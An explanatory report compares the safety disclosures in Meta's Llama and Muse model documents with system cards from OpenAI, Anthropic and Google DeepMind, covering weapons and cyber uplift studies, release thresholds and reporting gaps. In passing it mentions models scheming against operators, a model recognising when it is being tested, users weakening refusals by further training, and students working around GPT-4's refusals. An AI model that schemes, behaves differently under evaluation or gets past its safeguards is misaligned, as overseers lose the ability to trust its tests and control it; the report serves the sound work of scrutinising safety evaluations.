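# Meta's Llama risk assessments compared with the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

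## Choosing which documents to compare

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released its Llama language models between 2023 and 2025. Language models are the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone could download, run and change a Llama model. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are closed developers, meaning they kept their leading models on computers they controlled and sold access to them. All four companies published documents about the dangers they had tested for, but these documents differ in scope, depth and how much outsiders took part in the testing. A fair comparison therefore starts with choosing which documents to compare.

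### System cards and the tests in them

A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, the tests that informed its release and its safeguards. In the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) calls such cards an industry standard. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card", while Google and Meta have mostly used "model card". In 2026 Meta introduced a longer document, the Safety & Preparedness Report.

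Much of this reporting is based on promises. In July 2023 several companies told the White House that they would publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and to be open about their risk assessments. According to Nolan's summary, neither promise requires particular tests, which helps explain why the cards vary so much.

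The most important part of a card here is the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help someone cause severe harm or cause it by itself. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta's study of cyber risks in its Llama 3 models, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test. They gave hacking challenges to novice and expert volunteers who had the largest Llama 3 model as an assistant, and compared their progress with that of people using search engines. The difference is the model's uplift. They also tested whether the model could carry out the phases of a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows machine by itself.

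A developer can run such tests before adding safeguards (pre-mitigation), which shows what the model is able to do, or afterwards (post-mitigation), which shows what a user can still get out of it despite its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters around it. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a closed model from 2026, Meta's staff judged that the model probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" risk after them. Comparing the second rating with another company's pre-mitigation result would not show which model was more dangerous. Those risk levels come from Meta's safety framework, the published policy in which a developer states which risks it tests for and which results change its decisions.

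### Open weights and hosted models

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download, inspect and modify the model, instead of having access only through Meta's own products or programming interface (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta and many journalists call this "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because a developer can publish the weights without releasing the training data.

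A company that hosts its model can alter or withdraw it for everybody at once. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that its new model Grok 4 would search for Musk's views when a user asked for its own. xAI rewrote the model's standing instructions and, as Nolan reported, promised further adjustments as needed. A company that has published its model's weights cannot do this to copies on other people's machines. Under the licence printed with Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* card, Meta may end its agreement with a user who breaks the terms. The user must then delete the model, but Meta cannot delete the user's copy.

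Hosting also lets a company watch for misuse. Wan and colleagues note that a host can reduce the risk of phishing by monitoring how customers use the model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that no evaluation is exhaustive, so automated systems monitor live traffic on Muse Spark for problems that the tests missed. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, runs on a personal computer with no network connection, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* card, so Meta has no traffic to monitor.

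People who run an open-weight model can leave out or weaken its safeguards. With Llama 3, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs, but whoever runs the model decides whether to install it. The model itself is also trained to refuse some requests, and a user with the weights can weaken those refusals by training it further. A refusal rate in an open-weight card therefore describes the model as released, and is much weaker evidence about the versions people may be running a month later.

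The distinction between open-weight and closed models is less sharp in practice, because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies that can monitor and filter their use. But people can also run these models themselves, and someone planning serious harm has good reason to do so.

### The pairings

Models change quickly enough that a gap of even a year can make a comparison misleading. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest model with almost 50 times the computation used for the largest Llama 2, released a year earlier. Testing methods changed as well. If the Llama 2 documents of 2023 are compared with a closed developer's 2025 card, much of the contrast will come from two years of progress in the whole field. Each Llama release is therefore best compared with closed models that came out within about five months of it.

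| Meta's release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 2 (July 2023) | none |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Gemini 1.5 (February 2024) |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | o3 (April 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) |

Google has no entry in the first row because its first Gemini model appeared only in December 2023. The "405B" in the second row stands for 405 billion parameters.

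Models released at the same time may differ in capability. In July 2024 the Llama Team claimed quality comparable to that of GPT-4, which was then sixteen months old. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls that critics widely panned Llama 4 as a dud. A weaker model poses less risk, so a less detailed report on it is not necessarily a lapse. But a developer knows that its model is too weak to be dangerous only if it has tested the model or can point to a stronger one that someone else has tested.

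Meta's 2026 models allow a comparison of open and closed releases within one company. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026 as a closed model, at first mainly for use in its own apps. Muse Glimmer followed on August 10 with open weights. Meta assessed both under the same safety framework, which it says applies equally to open and closed releases. Comparing the two removes differences between companies but leaves a large difference in ability. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it to imitate the larger Muse Spark, a method called distillation. *Muse Glimmer* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a score of 35 for Glimmer on the firm's index of general ability, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship that August. (Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models, scored 14.) If Glimmer's card is shorter than Muse Spark's report,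 the reason may be mainly Glimmer's lower ability rather than its openness.

Meta released a closer match on October 15, 2026, when it published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave this version additional safety training because its weights would be open. The open model was still probably not Meta's strongest. The company had unveiled two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days earlier, according to an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

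### Which of Meta's documents count

The main document for Llama 2 is the research paper Meta published with the model in July 2023, which discusses safety. For Llama 4, it is the April 2025 model card, which covers both models of that generation, Scout and Maverick, and has a section on "critical risks".

Llama 3.1 needs more care because Meta spread its assessment over three documents. The Llama Team's paper deals mostly with data, architecture and training, and keeps its safety analysis to one section. The model card gives a summary. The detail on cyber attacks is in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, where Wan and colleagues assess eight risks and state the limitations of each test next to its result. In their phishing simulation, which had 250 test cases for each model, a second language model played the victim and four people graded a sample of the conversations. A reader who stops at the model card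 will miss nearly all of this and underestimate what Meta did. The fair comparison is between all three documents and one OpenAI or Anthropic system card.

The name "Llama 3" is ambiguous. Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024, and the 3.1 versions in July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses "Llama 3" throughout for brevity, but all its results are for the 3.1 models, so they are not evidence about what Meta tested before the April release.

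Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published benchmark scores, while the version most people received did less well. Those scores measured ability, not safety, so the episode does not discredit the risk tests in the Llama 4 card. But it is another good reason to check, in any company's card, that the tested model is the one released.

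Muse Spark's assessment is also split across more than one document. The main report covers the model in its "Thinking" setting, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode that coordinates several copies of the model on one problem. For Muse Glimmer, the document to read is the model card, which has a short section on severe risks.

Counting pages cannot settle any of this, because a short account of a well-designed experiment can be more useful than a chapter of benchmark scores. The main Muse Spark report is more than 150 pages long, but the assessment of catastrophic risks takes up only about 55 of them. Much of the rest covers topics such as the model's personality and its tendency to flatter.

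### Late and missing reports

A report can inform a decision about a model only if it exists when someone makes that decision, so the comparison should list each report's date next to its model's release date.

By this measure Meta did well in July 2024. The Llama Team's paper and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* are both dated July 23, the day Llama 3.1 came out. The timing for Muse Spark is less clear. Meta presented the Safety & Preparedness Report as part of the launch in its release-day post of April 8, 2026, but the report is dated April 28. Either the full text came twenty days after the model, or Meta revised an earlier text. At least some findings were public on release day, because Kahn's article of April 8 mentions the model's 98% refusal rate on a bioweapons benchmark and how unusually often it recognised that it was being tested. The report for the next version, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation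 Report* (2026), is dated July 9, the day Meta announced the model.

The closed developers did not always publish their system cards on time either. Nolan wrote in July 2025 that Google and OpenAI had both come under scrutiny for releasing models before publishing the system cards for them. People usually have in mind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both released that spring, but Nolan names neither. Her article supports the general charge, but it does not establish how late either card was, or whether OpenAI published one for GPT-4.1 at all. This matters for the 2025 pairing, which includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it would be wrong to judge Llama 4's card by a standard of complete and timely reporting that Meta's competitors were not meeting.

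xAI went further and released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card. By September one existed, since xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) refers back to a test "first introduced in our Grok 4 model card". A report that is missing in one month may only be late, so any claim that a company published nothing needs a date attached.

A late report is a bigger problem when the weights are public, because the company can't take back copies that people have downloaded. It can still restrict a hosted model if outsiders find a serious gap in the report. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it published a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon", so other people will already have the model by the time outsiders can check that report.

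### Unreported and not run

A test's absence from these documents doesn't prove that the developer never ran it. If a card includes no test of a model's ability to do AI research, for example, the developer may have run one and kept the result private.

When critics assumed that xAI had skipped safety testing for Grok 4, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results. His statement is some evidence that the tests took place, though he is an adviser to xAI. It is not evidence of how good the tests were or what they found.

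Developers sometimes say what they did not measure. Meta rates Muse Glimmer's risk as "moderate or lower" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and loss of control, Meta's term for a model acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot correct it. Only the chemical and biological rating rests on tests of Glimmer itself. Meta marks the other two as "inferred", reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings. A table listing only the three ratings would wrongly suggest that Meta relied on tests of Glimmer in all three areas.

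Blank cells in a results table need the same attention. Meta's Muse Spark report compares the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology with that of its rivals, but leaves out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta explains that Claude refused too many of the questions for its score to be meaningful. The blank is therefore evidence about Claude's safeguards rather than its knowledge, and a zero would have been badly misleading.

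"Not reported" is therefore the right entry for a missing test, unless the developer has said it was "not run". Readers can still fault the developer for not reporting a test, because people outside the company cannot check unpublished results. For someone deciding whether to trust a model, a secret test is little more useful than no test. But if the developer did run the test, the complaint is about disclosure, and the company could resolve it by publishing the results.

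## Listing the dangers tested and the results that would block release

After pairing the documents, a reader can go through them danger by danger and note what each developer disclosed. Noting the names alone would flatter any company with a long list, so it helps to ask five things about each danger:

- Does the developer name it as something it tested for?
- Does it describe the method well enough for a reader to know what the model had to do?
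- Does it give a number, preferably next to a score for human experts or another model?
- Has it published a risk threshold, the level at which its own safety framework requires safeguards or a halt?
- Does it state where the model fell against that threshold, and tie the release decision to the answer?

A score of 60% on a virology test means little to most readers unless they know what score would have worried the developer. If a company publishes a threshold but no score, readers must take its word that the model stayed below it. Adding up the answers on scores and thresholds would hide which one is missing, so it is better to keep them separate.

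In Meta's work on Llama 3.1 and cyber attacks, Wan and colleagues published detailed scores, but Meta had no published threshold to compare them with. Whether the lack of a threshold counts against Meta depends on when the model was released. Companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2 had all come out by then.

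| Pairing | Meta's published framework at release | Closed developers' published frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | None | None |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | None | METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024, none of them Meta's |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | All three had one |

Llama 2's lack of a threshold therefore does not put it behind its 2023 rivals, but by mid-2024 Meta was behind at least some of its competitors. A framework counts as a rule for a model's release only if it existed before that release. Companies may have had internal rules earlier, but outsiders could not check a decision against them.

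### The 2025 cards side by side

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a comparison covering the 2025 pairing in July of that year. It recorded which dangers each developer tested, how much detail the card gave, and whether the developer rated the model under its own framework. The table below condenses those entries and adds Meta's conclusion on cyber risk from the Llama 4 card. "Rating" means the developer stated the model's level under its framework, which also determines what it had to do before release. "Scheming" means a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

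| Danger | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Numbers and a rating | Numbers and a rating | Numbers and a rating | Named; no numbers or rating |
| Cyber attacks | Numbers; no formal threshold | Numbers and a rating | Numbers and a rating | Named; a verdict in words |
| AI research | Numbers and a rating | Numbers and a rating | Numbers and a rating | Not reported |
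| Deception and scheming | Long assessment; no rating | A rating; details in a separate paper | Numbers from an outside tester; no rating | Not reported |
| Pages on severe risks | 36 of 122 | 8 of 17 | 16 of 31.5 | 1 of 14.5 |

The documents differ greatly in detail. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations on weapons alone. For cyber attacks, OpenAI used two scenarios on a simulated network and 100 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Google DeepMind ran a suite of challenges it had already published and 50 newer ones sorted by stage of attack.

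But the closed developers' cards have gaps too. Anthropic ran seven sets of cyber tests on Claude 4, although its framework had no formal cyber threshold, so no score on them could have triggered a written rule. All of OpenAI's evidence on scheming came from one outside group, Apollo Research. Anthropic's weapons section is labelled CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but most of the tests that the Future of Life Institute lists under it concern biology.

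Severe risks take up about half of OpenAI's card, nearly half of Google's, 30% of Anthropic's and 7% of Meta's. Anthropic wrote more than twice as many pages on the subject as OpenAI, but its share is lower because its card also has long chapters on other things, including an assessment of deception and hidden goals that the institute counted separately. The counts are approximate, since one of the institute's entries places that assessment on pages 19 to 48 and another on pages 22 to 51. The safest conclusion to draw from them is that Meta's single page on three dangers has no room to describe each test and its results, whatever the quality of the work behind it.

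### The critical-risks page of the Llama 4 card

The institute's entries on Llama 4 match the card, but they omit the section on child safety, which is not among the institute's categories, and Meta's conclusion about cyber attacks. Both are easy to find in the card, so such tables are best used only as a starting point.

Meta lists three "critical risks". The first is CBRNE, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but the text under that heading covers only chemical and biological ones. Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to find out whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase the ability of malicious actors to plan or carry out an attack. That is the right question, but the entry doesn't give the results. Meta says it also did further red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, to look for breaches of its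 content policies, and again gives no results.

A reader can infer from Llama 4's release that Meta found the chemical and biological risk acceptable, but not by what margin. The model may have done very badly at the tasks or come close to being useful, and the card would read the same in either case.

On child safety, Meta describes filtering the training data, having a team of experts assess what the trained model could produce, and extending its benchmarks to cover several languages and inputs with several images. It gives no scores or conclusion here either. Child safety also differs from the other risks in the table because the harm comes from many separate abuses rather than one catastrophe. The closed developers lack an entry for it above only because the institute did not compare cards on it, so its place on Meta's list is not evidence that Meta did more.

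The cyber entry is the fullest. Meta first identified the abilities a model would need to automate an attack or make human attackers faster or more skilled. It then built challenges to test those abilities and ran them on Llama 4 and "peer models". The challenges covered automating attacks, finding and exploiting security flaws, and automating harmful sequences of tasks. Meta concluded that Llama 4 does not introduce a risk that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes.

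Readers can't check this verdict because Meta doesn't name the peer models, say how many challenges there were, or publish scores for Llama 4 or the others. The verdict is also narrower than it may seem, since a model could be quite useful to an ordinary fraudster and still fall far short of enabling a catastrophe.

Meta also doesn't specify whether Llama Guard 3, the optional filter, was on when it tested for the critical risks. For everyday uses such as chatbots, it says it evaluated Llama and the filter together.

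Putting the Llama 4 entries next to the cyber work of 2024 gives this record:

| Release and danger | Named | Method | Number | Threshold published | Release tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, cyber attacks | Yes | In detail | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 4, CBRNE | Yes | In outline | No | For chemical and biological only | Not stated |
| Llama 4, child safety | Yes | In outline | No | No | Not stated |
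| Llama 4, cyber attacks | Yes | In outline | No | Yes | Verdict given, but no rating |

Meta disclosed less about cyber attack risks for Llama 4 than it had for Llama 3.1 nine months earlier. This comparison is useful because it doesn't hold Meta to another company's practices.

Other readers of the card mostly agree with these entries, and none of them found a number in it. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on disclosure, gives Meta a point for naming the risks it considered. It gives no point for results, because its standard requires precise figures for most of the named risks. Fair-minded readers will differ on the "Method" entry. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found only minimal detail in the cyber entry, but in a later table it credited Meta with describing its threat modelling and how it built its challenges.

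### The rules that decide a release

Meta (2025) adopted its first Frontier AI Framework on February 3, two months before it released Llama 4. Under the framework, Meta's staff start with a catastrophic outcome and map how someone could cause it. They then write a "threat scenario" for an essential part of that path and list the abilities a model would need to help with it.

The framework lists three outcomes for cyber attacks: an automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them, and large-scale fraud that does widespread economic damage. For chemistry and biology, the outcomes are the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of known high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new biological weapons. The framework lists no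 outcomes for nuclear or radiological weapons, or for a model acting on its own against its operators. To be included, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun.

Testing has two stages. Meta first checks whether the model has the abilities that the scenarios call for. If it doesn't, training continues and Meta keeps watching. If it does, Meta runs deeper tests, which may include experiments on how much the model helps people. The results lead to one of three levels:

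- At "moderate", the model would give no significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and Meta may release it.
- At "high", it would give significant uplift without making the scenario possible. Meta will not release it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- At "critical", it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If safeguards cannot fix this, Meta stops development.

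Meta sets no numerical threshold between these levels. It acknowledges that the science of evaluation cannot yet provide a firm measure of "significant" uplift, so experts weigh the evidence and senior managers approve the final assessment. An outsider therefore could not work out the rating, even with all of Meta's test results.

The closed developers' rules have a similar shape. The table compares them on the lowest threshold for biological weapons, using the versions in METR's survey of December 2025. (Anthropic has since replaced its version, in February 2026.)

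| Developer | Dangers covered | Lowest threshold for biological weapons | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | High: significant uplift towards a threat scenario | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Sufficient safeguards before release |
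| Anthropic | CBRN; AI research; cyber, without a formal threshold | CBRN-3: significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon | Stronger safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | CBRN uplift level 1: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigation of the heightened risk |

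OpenAI's upper level, Critical, is for abilities that create a new kind of threat, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel weapon. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Like Meta's framework, OpenAI's can therefore restrict work on a model before release. METR found that all four companies set out conditions for halting both release and development.

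Anthropic's Capability Thresholds, such as CBRN-3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describe what a model can do, and its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the matching sets of safeguards it then requires. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the level for models that might help people make such weapons, and published a separate 25-page report on the protections, as the Future of Life Institute notes. For several tests on its later model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also gave the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which comes closest to a rule that an outsider could apply.

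Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. It sets an alert threshold below each level as an early warning. According to a later table by the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyber attacks but did not reach the Critical Capability Level. Readers can see from these two results how close the model was to that level. The Llama 4 card gives no information of this kind.

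The frameworks also use different baselines for uplift, which can matter more than the wording of the levels. OpenAI asks how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's baseline likewise excludes generative AI. In Meta's 2025 framework, the comparison group in an uplift study can use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models".

Meta's baseline therefore moves whenever a rival releases something better. Suppose a new model makes a novice much more capable than a search engine would, but no more capable than a chatbot already on the market. The model gives substantial help by OpenAI's measure but almost none by Meta's. Meta's measure is a sensible way to assess what a release adds to existing dangers, but a long series of releases could each add very little and together add a great deal, without any of them reaching "high".

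Meta did not say whether it applied its framework to Llama 4, and it may not have. According to its introduction, the framework covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but according to its appendix, a model has to exceed them. Llama 4 may not have met either definition. The card's conclusion on cyber risk uses the framework's language about threat scenarios and catastrophic outcomes, but the page on critical risks contains no rating and does not mention the framework.

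### A well-rated framework and a thin card

In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Meta scored highest on risk modelling, which means setting out how a model could lead to harm, with 41%. xAI came second with 31%, and no other company scored above 29%. Overall, Meta came fourth with 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) and well behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%).

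Meta received the best score for risk modelling but published the thinnest card in the 2025 pairing. The researchers rated only the framework and ignored model cards, partly because the depth of cards varies even within one company, so the thin card did not lower Meta's score. Meta earned that score by publishing concrete scenarios of the kind described above.

In the framework, Meta also said only that it planned to continue sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers. It did not commit to reporting results or ratings, so the Llama 4 card's lack of detail is hard to call a breach.

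Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that their method will underrate a company with careful internal practices but sparse paperwork, and overrate one with detailed promises but poor follow-through. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without an independent audit. The paper also mentions a rating by AI Lab Watch, which counts a broader range of evidence and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' praise is relative, since even the best risk modelling in the industry scores between 25% and 50%. On their scale, 25% means that a company has partly addressed a point and 50% that it has done so moderately well.

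The high rating makes the card look worse in one respect, because Meta spelled out its scenarios clearly enough for a reader to see exactly which results are missing. In one scenario, small groups of people with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta described this danger and listed the abilities involved two months before releasing Llama 4, but the card does not report whether Llama 4 could help such a group.

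### Wider coverage in 2026

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* before it released Muse Spark. The new framework adds loss of control to the two existing areas, and considers two failures that could make such a disaster possible. Meta could lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, or to monitor the model in use.

Meta also changed its tests for risk ratings. A model now counts as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The stricter condition, "uniquely enable", remains one of two ways a model can reach the critical level. To count as new enough to include, an outcome must now be one that someone with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI" could not achieve, so Meta no longer excludes an outcome just because a rival's chatbot has already made it possible. This brings Meta closer to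 the baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The new framework also softened other wording. The instruction for high risk changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", and the one for critical risk changed from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations". The change at the high level is smaller than it sounds, since the old rules also allowed a release once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. At the critical level, both versions let work continue only if Meta can get the risk under control.

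The most important addition for readers of Meta's cards is a promise to publish a preparedness report for every release of a frontier model, closed or open. Each report is to cover the evaluation results, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision in every risk area, which would answer all five questions. However, Meta may redact trade secrets and need only publish "in a timely manner". Meta also says it will promptly update a report when a closed model becomes an open release, but it sets no deadline, so the delayed report on Muse Spark Open fits this wording.

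The first report under the new framework, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is much more thorough than the Llama 4 card. For chemical and biological weapons, it separates tests of knowledge that legitimate scientists also need from tests of the "bottlenecks" in an attack, such as acquiring, producing and delivering an agent. It gives scores for both and compares them with those of other companies' models. On several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts.

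Meta then shows how the scores led to the "high risk" rating before safeguards. Its staff gave Muse Spark that rating because they could not rule out that the unprotected model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk approved the release once refusals and monitoring had lowered the rating. For Llama 4, Meta gave readers only its assurance that a cyber catastrophe was not plausible.

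In the other two areas, Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" from the start. It said the model was well below its rivals in hacking ability and lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies that loss of control would require. But Meta does not give a score at which any of these ratings would have changed.

Readers can partly compare Meta's results with the closed developers' cards of early 2026, because Meta reprints some of their figures. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark had a success rate of 65.4%, against 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic used 37 of the 40 challenges, while Meta used all of them. Meta also reprints a result on another cyber test from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4. On cyber attacks, at least, all three companies were publishing numbers for some of the same tests, which Meta was not doing a year earlier.

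The nearest good comparison for the full list of dangers is the Future of Life Institute's later table, which covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers reported on weapons, cyber attacks, AI research and some form of deception. Meta now covers AI research and deception under loss of control, so it has caught up with what the closed developers were testing in 2025. Meta also tested Muse Spark on chemical weapons separately from biological ones, whereas Anthropic ran no evaluations of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

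Meta's new framework still omits radiological and nuclear risks, which Google DeepMind's experts tested in Gemini, and harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind's framework includes. Child safety, a "critical risk" in the Llama 4 card, is also not one of the new framework's three areas. A separate chapter covers Meta's checks of Muse Spark against its content policies, but Meta says it gives no quantitative results for them.

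Meta thought Muse Spark might help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons, the third of its chemical and biological outcomes, but it also put off the full assessment of this risk until a future deployment called for it. It did so because people could use the model only through Meta's own products, with no programming interface for outside developers. Muse Spark Open removes that restriction, so the report Meta has promised for it should include the missing assessment.

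## Weighing the evidence on weapons and cyber attacks

Even a fully reported result is weak evidence if the test was poor. Meta and the closed developers all tested whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyber attacks, so their tests for these two dangers can be compared.

Some of the tests are automated, with the model working alone. Others are participant studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help.

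Automated tests are easy to repeat, but many of those on biology are no longer very informative. Models have quickly come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4, because its previous model had already passed the threshold of concern on a virology test that combines text and images. Anthropic had set that threshold at 22.1%, the average score of human experts.

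Participant studies are stronger evidence because they directly measure uplift, which the safety frameworks address. They are also slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. Meta ran participant studies on both weapons and cyber attacks in 2024.

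### Planning an attack with Llama 3

The chemical and biological study appears in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta gave two-person teams six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. The plan had to cover acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Some teams were "low-skill", with no formal training, and others were "moderate-skill", with some training and practical experience in science or operations.

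The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored every plan at each of the four stages for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. To even out differences between the scorers, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts typically compare and revise their judgments over several rounds. It then combined the stage scores into one overall score.

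The teams with Llama did not do significantly better. This was also true when Meta looked separately at the 70B and 405B models, and at chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the danger of such attacks.

The design has two strengths. Its six-hour planning exercise makes people deal with restricted materials, laboratory procedures and secrecy, which a multiple-choice test cannot do. The participants also match the low- and moderate-skill attackers described in Meta's later framework.

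The reporting is much weaker. Meta does not give the number of teams, the average scores, the difference between the two conditions or any range of uncertainty around that difference. It also does not say whether it assigned teams at random or whether the scorers knew which teams had used Llama. It mentions a preliminary study with a "robust power analysis", a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Meta says this showed that its sample was large enough, but it does not say how large an effect it was trying to detect.

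Meta published more than some of its critics have recognised. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main developers' reporting in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. They wrote that Meta's public disclosure about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was "a single vague statement", and quoted Meta's sentence reporting no meaningful uplift. This is wrong, because Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* spends five paragraphs on the study and describes the tasks, teams, tools and scoring. Their narrower complaint, that Meta doesn't make clear whether the participants used a version of Llama that would refuse dangerous requests, is fair.

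### Comparable studies from OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest contemporary study is one of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in January 2024, six months before Llama 3.1 came out. GPT-4 had already been out for ten months, so the study could not have informed its release. According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet and gave the other 25 GPT-4 as well.

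Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent, and spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each. Specialists scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than biologists without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI gave only the biologists a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals, so their smaller gains do not show that novices benefit less.

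None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. A study that makes many comparisons will probably find some differences by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold for each would be 0.5%.

However, OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no adjustment. (It doesn't specify whether this applies to the biologists, the students or both.) OpenAI could have used the same data to report either "significant uplift" or "no significant uplift". It published the figures and told readers about both analyses. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in a test for dangerous abilities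 a missed warning may do far more harm than a false alarm.

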